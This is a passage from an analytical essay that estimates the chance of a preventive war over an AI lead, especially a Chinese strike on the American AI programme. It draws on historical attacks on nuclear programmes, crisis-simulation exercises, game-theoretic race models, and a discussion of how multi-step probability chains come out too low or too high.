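If leaders wait, they might learn that they don't need to attack. The rule above leaves this out because it only compares attacking now with never attacking. In the first example, an attack prevents losses of 20 and causes losses of 15, for a net gain of 5. Suppose that in a year the leaders will know for certain whether the lead is decisive, and that by then better defences will have cut s from 0.4 to 0.3. Half the time, they learn that the lead isn't decisive and don't attack. The other half, they attack for a net gain of 15. Waiting is therefore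 worth 7.5, compared with 5 for attacking now, so they should wait even though the rule favours attacking.

If s would fall to 0.2 within the year, though, waiting is worth only 2.5, so they should attack now. Leaders have much less reason to be patient if they think their chance to use force is disappearing, as they would if they accepted Mazarr's argument about superintelligence.

The abstract of Mueller's July 2025 RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or how close the danger is. Restraint seems more likely between nuclear powers, because everyone understands what a nuclear war would do, while the harm from losing an AI race is only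 predicted. That could change if leaders believed they had only weeks left to act.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best historical evidence comes from attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that such cases were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged.

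Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is unlikely to be chance, but its strength is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the original code on the original data, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the theory is right.

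China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, and their foreign policies diverge. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. An American attack on China would meet all three conditions, but if China were the lagging state, its target would be a democracy. This is a modest reason to think an American attack more likely than a Chinese one.

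Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Most came during wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Attacks outside a war are much rarer. The best-known is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq, which killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian but did not start a war.

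Governments have also come close to attacking nuclear programmes and then held back. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked Washington in the 1970s to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not encourage it. In 1994, according to the US defence secretary William Perry, American officials "were prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but a diplomatic deal ended the crisis.

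There is some disagreement about whether costs put leaders off. In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. They concluded that states will accept substantial costs if the threat seems serious enough. But Fuhrmann's individual cases include several in which costs clearly mattered. Indian officials worried that the world would condemn them, and George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". (Israel then bombed it, and few leaders complained.)

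Both findings can be right, because the statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons. They show that governments will risk missile attacks, terrorism or a closed shipping lane, but not that they will risk losing their own cities.

Leaders could also face less political backlash for attacking if states agreed on rules beforehand. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that, in an extreme case, a coalition might threaten force against a state that broke agreed AI safety standards. He distinguishes this from a strike on a rival that has violated no standard. An attack to enforce agreed standards would probably bring less condemnation, though the target's missiles would be just as dangerous.

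### China in the 1960s and Iran in the 2020s

When President Kennedy considered using force to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. American officials held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The United States held back even though it was far stronger and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This case is relevant to the route in which the leading state attacks to protect its lead. But a few Chinese bombs would not have left the United States defenceless, so L was much smaller than it would be for a government that expected to lose all ability to resist.

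By contrast, the number of targets and the risk of retaliation did not prevent attacks on Iran. Years earlier, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, and warned that so many targets made success less likely than against a single reactor. Fuhrmann also named the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a possible form of retaliation. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then bombed facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In late February 2026 both countries attacked Iran again and began a wider war.

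The two rounds came less than nine months apart, which suggests that the attackers did not think the first had done enough, and that governments will sometimes use force to gain a delay rather than a permanent halt, as the six-month standard in the fourth step assumes. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its missiles could not threaten the American mainland. The attacks should raise estimates of how willing leaders are to strike a weaker enemy but barely change estimates for China and the United States.

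### Choosing cases to compare

Nobody has attacked a rival to stop AGI, so an estimator who wants a historical starting point has to choose a class of similar cases. That choice can affect the estimate more than any detail of the cases themselves.

Fuhrmann's survey covers the period up to about 2011. If we add the attacks on Iran, count each pair of attacker and target once, and leave out pairs already at war, there are roughly five pairs in which a state attacked the nuclear programme of a country without the bomb. In another seven, a state seriously considered attacking but held back. There are also three possible cases involving nuclear-armed targets, none of which led to an attack. Some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese facilities in 1969, and Libya hoped to attack Israel's Dimona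 plant in 1981.

A broader class would include every year in which two nuclear-armed rivals faced each other, whether or not anyone proposed an attack. The United States has faced the Soviet Union and then Russia since 1949, and China since 1964. Adding Moscow and Beijing since 1964 and India and Pakistan since 1998 gives about 229 years of rivalry across the four pairs, with no known preventive attack on a nuclear programme.

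Zero attacks in three cases doesn't mean that the probability is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of cases. It gives these starting points:

| Comparison class | Attacks | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Target without nuclear weapons, attack at least seriously considered | 5 of 12 | 43% |
| Nuclear-armed target, attack considered or urged | 0 of 3 | 20% |
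| Any five years of rivalry between two nuclear powers | 0 in 229 years | 2% |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, though all three come from history. The 43% is probably too high even for its own class, because historians know about every open attack but not every plan a government discussed and dropped. The 20% depends almost entirely on the correction, since three cases provide very little information. The 2% is the firmest number but describes the wrong situation, because in most of those years neither government thought it was about to become defenceless.

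The second class most closely matches the fifth step, which assumes that leaders have both a motive and an option. An estimator could start from 20%, raise it because the stakes would be higher than in any of the three cases, and lower it because neither the Soviet Union in the early 1950s nor China in 1969 could have destroyed its enemy's cities on the scale that China and the United States could today. I guess that the downward adjustment should be larger, at least for open strikes, though this isn't obvious.

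### Would nuclear powers fight over AI?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. A data centre that designs drugs and answers customers' questions does not look threatening in the way a missile base does. Leaders would have to explain to their generals and public why destroying the data centre was worth risking millions of lives.

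They also think either country might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this is especially likely if the rival's best AI systems are *evidently* going through an intelligence explosion. Even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

The Cuban precedent is in one respect stronger than it first appears, because Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war to remove Soviet missiles that would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. Kennedy ran that risk over a modest shift in power, so a president who expected the country to become permanently defenceless might run a larger one.

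In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy rejected the air strikes that several advisers wanted, and instead imposed a naval blockade and made a deal. A government frightened by a rival's AI could similarly issue an ultimatum or stop shipments of chips. Such measures might make an attack unnecessary, or they might fail and lead to a war that neither government initially chose. Kennedy could tell from aerial photographs whether the Soviet Union was removing its missiles, but it would be much harder to check whether a rival had stopped improving its algorithms.

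The Cuban precedent therefore supports a fairly high probability that frightened leaders would provoke a dangerous crisis, but a much lower probability that they would order an attack. Anyone citing Cuba as evidence for the fifth step should say which probability they are estimating.

### What people choose in exercises

Researchers can also study what people decide in a simulated crisis. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants who thought that getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage pressed for a more aggressive response. The rule predicts this for a higher b, but pressing for a tougher policy in a seminar is very different from ordering an attack.

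*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject. About half of them read a scenario in which they were the American president. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon give it control of the country's systems, including its military. In this group, 38% said they would authorise an immediate strike "using all available capabilities".

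That is probably eight people out of 21, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 21% to 59%. The wording also strongly encourages a yes. The advisers are unanimous, they call the danger existential, and they expect no further reliable intelligence in time, which removes the main reason to wait. The scenario mentions neither China's nuclear weapons nor any alternative to a strike. In effect, it supplies a high b, suggests a high s and leaves out C. Given this wording, it is perhaps more surprising that most participants refused than that some agreed.

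Unlike presidents, the forum readers also had no generals to question, no allies to consult and no risk of dying in the retaliation. The 38% should not be used as the probability of the fifth step in a chain, but it does show that some people who have thought about AI risk can imagine giving the order.

The experiment was mainly designed to measure whether reading about a crisis makes people more or less hopeful about cooperation. In this tiny sample, a frightening story made cooperation seem more likely. Those who read the scenario gave probabilities five to nine percentage points higher for all four forms of American and Chinese cooperation they were asked about. On average, they put the chance that the two countries would at some point robustly pause AI development at 19%, against 13% in the other group. This bears on a dilemma that Import AI describes: telling policymakers how powerful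 AI could become may prepare them for it, but could also give them the beliefs that make a preventive attack attractive.

### A figure for the fifth step

Given the first four steps, 3% to 25% is a defensible illustrative range for the probability of a non-nuclear Chinese attack on the American AI programme, including anything from covert sabotage to missile strikes. An estimator might choose a figure near 3% if they think nuclear deterrence works much as it did in the Cold War and Chinese leaders would rather wait, bargain or copy American advances. Someone who gives more weight to cheap and deniable cyberattacks, or to how desperate the leaders would be by this point, could reasonably go as high as 25%.

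Multiplying by the earlier 0.3% to 8% gives a probability of roughly 0.01% to 2% that China makes such an attack by the end of 2036. To get the probability of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the estimator also has to multiply by the share of attacks that escalate that far. The invented 15% share used earlier would reduce the top of the range to about 0.3%. That share should be lower if most of the attacks are covert sabotage, and higher if leaders would attack only on a scale large enough to cause a long delay.

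## Allowing for connections between the steps

If Chinese leaders expect AGI within five years, see the United States well ahead, fear that its lead will be decisive, and have a plan that could delay it, then AI is probably advancing quickly and relations with Washington are probably bad. Both conditions also make the leaders more likely to attack. Multiplying unconditional probabilities ignores this and can give far too low an estimate, as in the earlier example of the late bus. (The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky counts this failure among three errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy.) Other connections make later steps less likely, and ignoring those makes the estimate too high.

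### Causes that affect several steps

A common cause raises or lowers the probability of several steps together. Fast AI progress makes AGI look near and can turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability, which makes the lead look decisive. Hostility between the two states affects later steps, because a hostile government is more likely to see its rival's AI as a weapon, to pay for ways of sabotaging it, and to use them.

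Hostility between the United States and China could change a good deal within the window. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller finds it remarkable that so many writers predict breathtaking technological change but assume the two countries will stay as hostile as they are now. Mueller expects both to change leaders before AGI arrives, though this assumes AGI won't arrive before the 2030s, which is later than Hassabis now predicts.

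How seriously leaders take AGI may be the broadest common cause. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence because whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. The argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, that governments know this, and that they act to protect their own survival. But a Chinese government that knew this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk war to stop it. The beliefs that motivate a race therefore also make conflict more likely.

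Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without running this risk. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The United States might keep its project secret, but the power use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

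Katzke and Futerman are criticizing other people's assumptions, which they adopt without defending. Their argument gives no reason to think that Chinese leaders will consider an American lead decisive, only a reason to assign a higher probability to an attack *if* they do. It also gives a reason to expect American enthusiasm for a race and Chinese alarm to grow together. American advocates of racing contribute to this. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

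They also describe a more direct connection. If spies can steal an American project's results, China can keep pace and has less need to attack. Very tight security would prevent theft, which could preserve the American lead, but it would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

### Two worlds

An invented example shows how large the error from ignoring a common cause can be. In an alarmed world, AI progress is fast, the two states are hostile and their leaders take AGI seriously. In a calm world, none of this is true. The estimator gives the alarmed world a 25% chance and the calm world 75%. The last step is a decision to go to war. Within each world the steps are independent, so the estimator can multiply their probabilities.

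| Step | Alarmed world | Calm world | Weighted average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI looks near | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One state looks clearly ahead | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| The lagging state thinks the lead decisive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| It has military options | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Its leaders choose war | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| **Product** | 13.6% | 0.03% | 0.45% | 3.4% |

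The true chance of war is 0.25 × 13.6% + 0.75 × 0.03%, or about 3.4%. Multiplying the weighted averages gives about 0.45%, which is too low by a factor of about 7.5.

The right-hand column can be reproduced by counting outcomes across 10,000 possible futures, 2,500 of them alarmed and 7,500 calm. AGI looks near in 2,250 of the alarmed futures and 3,750 of the calm ones, or 6,000 in all. Of these, one state looks clearly ahead in 2,025 alarmed and 1,875 calm futures, which is 3,900 out of 6,000, or 0.65. This is higher than the average of 0.60 because the previous step removed a larger share of the calm futures than of the alarmed ones.

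The same thing happens at every later step. The alarmed world's share of the remaining futures starts at 25% and rises to 38% once AGI looks near, 52% once one state looks clearly ahead, 81% once the lagging state thinks the lead decisive, and 91% once it has military options. That leaves 1,134 alarmed futures and about 112 calm ones. War follows in 340 of the alarmed futures and two of the calm ones, or 342 out of 1,246, which is a probability of 0.27.

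The 9% average for the last step is correct as an unconditional probability, but it is the wrong number to multiply by. Three-quarters of the futures it averages over are calm, and calm futures rarely lead to a decision about war. Correcting this step from 0.09 to 0.27 triples the final estimate, which accounts for much of the error. The corrections to the other steps together raise the estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

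Almost all of the 3.4% comes from the alarmed world, so the total is nearly proportional to the chance of being in that world. The probability of war would be 1.4% if that chance were 10%, and 5.5% if it were 40%. Someone who accepted these step probabilities would learn more from studying how likely the alarmed world is than from refining any number in the calm column.

### Progress too fast to stop

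Every factor discussed so far that makes one step more likely also makes the others more likely. Very fast progress is an exception, because it could make leaders desperate to attack but leave them no time to do it. Katzke and Futerman note that if one state pulled ahead gradually, the losing side could see the result coming and intervene long before the lead became decisive. A sudden jump would give the losing side much less warning.

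In the two-world example, suppose progress is this fast in 10 of the alarmed world's 25 percentage points of probability, and the chance of a usable military option in those futures falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The probability of war then drops from 3.4% to 2.3%. Leaders who saw that they were losing the option might be more willing to use it, but doubling their willingness to fight in those futures, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the total only to 2.5%.

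The speed of AI progress also affects how long the danger lasts. Kreps argues, in Kreps and colleagues, that faster progress could be safer because it shortens the most dangerous time, the ambiguous period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The precedent is the early nuclear age, which had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. In the same volume, Brundage argues that fast progress is itself dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes international crises more likely.

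Both effects can be real, and their sizes determine which matters more. If the ambiguous period lasts ten years with a 1% risk of war each year (an invented figure), the total risk is 9.6%. Cutting the period to three years reduces the total to 3%. But if the rush raises the yearly risk to 4%, the total over three years is 11.5%, which is higher than over the ten slower years. Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress reasonably well. Fast progress in secret would shorten the period without making it any less ambiguous.

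### A threat that holds the leading state back

The lagging state's military options can deter its rivals from creating the situation in which it would use them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this effect in their theory that the threat of sabotage will deter any state from bidding for AI dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar situation, in which the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI progress slow. This would require an unusual level of security at AI projects, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

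If such deterrence works, a clear lead is evidence that the threat was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the lagging state would have good attack options in half of all futures. The leading state pulls clearly ahead in 70% of the futures where those options are poor, but in only 30% of those where they are good, because there it fears sabotage. It is therefore clearly ahead in half of all futures, and the lagging state has good options in 30% of that half, so the chance of both is 15%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities, 50% each, would wrongly give 25%.

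The numbered premises from IAPS include the leading state's reaction, and each is conditional on the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires. The premises are that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, that China will then sabotage the project or threaten to do so, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. The danger of war comes mainly from cases where the United States does not back down, so the estimate should use the probability that the third premise is false. With invented probabilities of 50%, 50% and 80% for the three premises, the chance of a confrontation in which the United States does not back down is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. Raising the 80% to 90% would halve that chance.

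There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. A threat can deter the leading state only if that state knows about it, so a cyberattack plan that Beijing keeps secret makes an attack possible without deterring anyone. A government might also respond to the threat by hurrying to build superintelligence if it agreed with Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that superintelligence could block an attack. Good attack options would then make a clear lead more likely.

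### Game models of a race

Game theorists have tried to work out what each side would do if it expected the other to react. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will get AGI, and both have the same information about the benefits and risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of accelerating, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still race, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. The risks include a conflict between great powers, so in this model the fear of war could help prevent the race that would lead to it.

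Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they think informed governments would rather hold back as long as the other side does too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from restraint and 1 + x from racing, so it should hold back whenever x is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, restraint requires little trust, but the 10 is an assumption, and a government that thought it could win safely would value racing alone much more.

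In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), anticipation mostly makes matters worse. The model starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition increases instability. Conditions for cooperation appear only in a further version, where the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate for both countries.

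The result for repeated play is surprising, because in many textbook games repetition helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other for cheating. Patell and Guest suggest one reason the textbook result might not apply to AI, which is that punishment needs a later round and a state with a decisive advantage might not have to face one. Root's model is a reason not to assume that governments will avoid a dangerous race if they foresee it. But a policy of mutual sabotage need not amount to war, so the model gives more support to a higher probability of some preventive attack than to a higher probability of a war with 1,000 battle deaths.

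### Why retaliation may deter an attack but not a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, helps explain why fear of catastrophe can restrain an attack without restraining a race. In Tan's model, "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, and nobody attacks anybody. Two identical, risk-neutral states compete for a prize worth V. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the state that deployed it (the leader) gets the prize except for a share S that goes to the other state (the follower). Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

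Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0. Each state then races for any prize worth more than 20, whether the loss from the disaster would be 100 or 1,000. If the prize is worth 50 and the disaster would mean a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 35, but the follower expects to lose 50. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss.

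Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and gets roughly zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds and D is the cost of retaliation when it fails, striking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the same numbers, the threshold is 120 when the loss from retaliation would be 100, and 1,020 when it would be 1,000. Fear of retaliation deters the state here because it can avoid the disaster by waiting.

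The lagging state in the chain is between these two cases. It can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but it also expects that waiting will leave it defenceless. Tan does not model this decision, but it is easy to add. If the state loses W by waiting, the threshold falls to (I + (1 − π)D − W) / π. With D at 100 and W at 40, it falls from 120 to 40. The fear of becoming defenceless also enters the rule for choosing to attack, as the loss that leaders hope to avoid.

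The risk of retaliation also connects what an attack could achieve with whether leaders would order it. Mueller thinks there must be some level of harm below which a preventive attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side is likely to know beforehand where that level lies. An attack large enough to delay a programme for a year is more likely to exceed it than one that causes a week of trouble. The probability that leaders choose force should therefore be lower when their only options are large, open strikes than when a quiet cyberattack would be enough.

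Frightened leaders also have an alternative to force. Tan expects that if a lagging state learned through monitoring that a rival was about to build AGI, it might rush out its own unsafe AGI in self-defence. This would make war less likely but an AI disaster more likely.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. If the follower got a quarter of the prize in Tan's model, the threshold for deploying would double from 20 to 40, and with an equal split neither state would have any reason to rush. Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence suggest that a state that came second would keep far more than nothing. The results also assume identical players, whereas the chain is about one state that is ahead and another that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a choice between racing and pausing, includes the size of the lead because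 a state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners.

None of the models provides a probability for the chain, but they suggest where to adjust it. Tan and Root both give reasons to doubt that shared danger alone will keep a state from pulling ahead. There is a stronger case for lowering the probability of an attack to account for expected retaliation, especially for open strikes on a nuclear-armed state.

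### Estimating world by world

An estimator can handle most of these connections by identifying the common causes, estimating the chain separately for each scenario they produce, and averaging the results. The factors in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* are a good place to look for these causes. A cause needs separate scenarios only if it affects at least two steps and the estimator is unsure about it. For example, China's possession of nuclear weapons affects several steps, but nobody doubts it, so the estimator can assume it in every scenario.

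Three yes-or-no causes produce eight possible worlds, more than most people can think about clearly. Three or four worlds are usually enough if they include the most important combinations of causes. The estimator should give each combination a probability directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of its causes, because the causes may be correlated. For instance, hostile governments are probably more likely to take a rival's AGI seriously.

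Within each world, the probabilities should allow for how both sides would react. The estimator should also check for connections the worlds have missed. If learning that the lagging state had good military options would still change the estimated probability that its leaders attack, the estimator should use a conditional probability inside that world or split the world again.

The table below does this for the earlier example. It splits the alarmed world by whether the leading state presses on, holds back for fear of sabotage, or advances too fast for anyone to stop it. All the figures are invented, and the five steps are in their usual order.

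| World | Chance of this world | Probabilities of the five steps | Chance of war in this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 75% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.02 | 0.03% |
| Alarmed, leading state presses on | 10% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 13.6% |
| Alarmed, leading state holds back | 5% | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Alarmed, progress too fast to stop | 10% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.9% |

Multiplying each world's chance of war by the chance of that world and adding the results gives 1.8%, so the connections that lower the risk have roughly halved the original 3.4%. The averaging has to come last, because averaging each step across the four worlds first and then multiplying would give 0.37%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

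## Why a chain can give too low or too high a number

An estimator who chooses sensible steps and averages across worlds in the right order can still end up far from the truth, because people misjudge probabilities in fairly predictable ways. Most of the debate has been about chains that give too low a number, but for preventive war some of the same errors raise the number.

### Silver's six hurdles

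In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six hurdles, ending with the party convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

By March 2016 Trump had cleared four of the six hurdles. A 50% chance of clearing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but people betting on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky made this gap his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win the convention. Few forecasters would have been willing to give such high numbers the previous summer.

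Trump's eventual win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The 25% is better evidence, because Silver's numbers implied it for a situation that later occurred. Still, comparing it with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, because market prices reflected how comfortably Trump had cleared the first four hurdles, while Silver's chain assumed only that he had cleared them.

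In a long account of what had gone wrong, Silver wrote that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model, according to Wang (2016) in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Wang also discusses the suggestion that Trump's chances should have started at 10% to 12%. Silver's figure was still only 12% or 13% in January, as Morris (2016) recalls in *Fortune*. If Silver had modestly raised the chance of clearing each of the six equal hurdles, from 50% to 69%, his result would have been 11%, seven times higher.

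### Three ways to come out too low

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't properly condition each step on the earlier ones. When Silver estimated Trump's chance of collecting delegates, he was probably picturing the candidate of August 2015, whom he expected to fade. He needed to picture a candidate who had already won primaries against a large field. In the earlier example of an alarmed and a calm world, the same error made the estimated risk of war 7.5 times too low.

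Knowing the rule is not enough to avoid this. Yudkowsky argues that people who suppose that something surprising has happened change their minds much less than people who watch it happen. An estimator may think Beijing is very unlikely to see an American lead in AI as decisive. If Beijing does see it that way, the estimator has misunderstood the Chinese government. The people who predicted its alarm have understood it better, so their opinion on whether it would attack should count for more. But it is hard to defer to them in advance, while still believing that they are wrong.

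People also avoid high probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. A cautious estimator might write 0.6 for every step in a chain when the true probability of each, given the earlier ones, is 0.8.

| Number of steps | Product at 0.8 each | Product at 0.6 each | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 8% | 4 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% | 18 |

An estimator who avoids strong confidence at each of ten steps can still end up more than 99% sure that the event will not happen. Anyone who wants a low number can get one by adding steps, and Yudkowsky thinks motivated sceptics are tempted to do so.

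The remaining error is to ignore other routes to the outcome. This did not matter much for Silver, but it does for preventive war, where the five-step product leaves out attacks by the leading state. A less obvious version of this error is to treat every step as required when strength at one could make up for weakness at another. For example, a student who needs an average above 50 across five papers, and has an even chance of beating 50 on each, has about a one-half chance of passing. Requiring a mark above 50 on every paper would put the chance at only 3%. The fourth step of the preventive-war chain has a little of this problem, because it requires an attack that would cause a six-month delay, and leaders who were desperate enough might go to war for a three-month delay.

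### Is it really a fallacy?

The chain rule can't be wrong, so calling a chain an example of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't refute it until the critic has found a wrong number in it or a route to the outcome that it leaves out. Yudkowsky's recommendation never to reason with such chains therefore goes too far.

The dispute over Yudkowsky's other example illustrates this. Jeff Kaufman had built a chain for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities did assume that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would fail given that society had not collapsed. He thought the only serious route to revival was scanning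 the brain and simulating it, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

Kaufman's defence is good on all those points, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a weakness. The chain implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be for a reason that also made the later steps more likely, such as cryonics having grown into a large and successful industry. With around 30 probabilities in the chain, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust dozens of numbers for them. He concedes that this is difficult, and that the difficulty is a reason to take the results less seriously.

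He also gives two arguments for using chains in general. The first is that they counter the planning fallacy, the habit of planning without allowing for everything that could go wrong. The second is that businesses use them successfully for "conversion funnels", in which a company estimates what share of people will visit its website, what share of those will sign up, and what share of those will pay. But a company can measure each share on thousands of customers, and nobody can do this for a government that fears a rival's AGI, so the success of conversion funnels is weak evidence that a chain will work for preventive war.

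### When another step helps

Adding a step is useful when there is separate evidence for it. The third step of the chain, for example, depends on whether AI could defeat China's nuclear deterrent and whether Beijing would believe a claim that it could. Splitting the step lets specialists in missile defence judge the first question and specialists in Chinese politics judge the second.

Splitting the fifth step into the generals recommending an attack, the leader approving it and the officers obeying would be much less useful. There is little evidence for any of these separately, so the estimator would have to guess three times instead of once. If a step with a true probability of 60% has three equally likely parts, each needs a conditional probability of about 84%. An estimator who chooses a more comfortable 75% for each gets 42% for the whole step, which is too low.

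Splitting a step can also expose an overlooked requirement. Someone who has been thinking only about China's fears may not have asked whether China could do anything about them. Adding that step should usually lower the estimate, and the lower number is a correction. The estimator can tell whether a lower number is a correction by asking whether the new step added a fact or only another guess.

### Errors that make the result too high

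Reluctance to use extreme numbers can make the final estimate too low or too high. If leaders would choose war 1% of the time and a cautious estimator writes 5%, the final estimate is five times too high even if every other step is accurate.

Most people have little intuition for probabilities this small. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they later gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Neither figure is very reliable as a forecast, but the gap suggests that an answer of 5% can mean little more than "unlikely".

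Vivid stories also lead to high estimates. Two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone, but a detailed combination often seems more plausible than a single event. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their experiments, conducted with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second scenario received higher probabilities, according to a companion essay, *Burdensome Details*.

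The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. A reason has the same effect in stories about AI and war. "China attacks an American data centre" sounds far-fetched. "Chinese spies discover that an American company is hiding a superintelligent model, and China attacks the data centre before the company can release it" sounds plausible, though it must be less probable.

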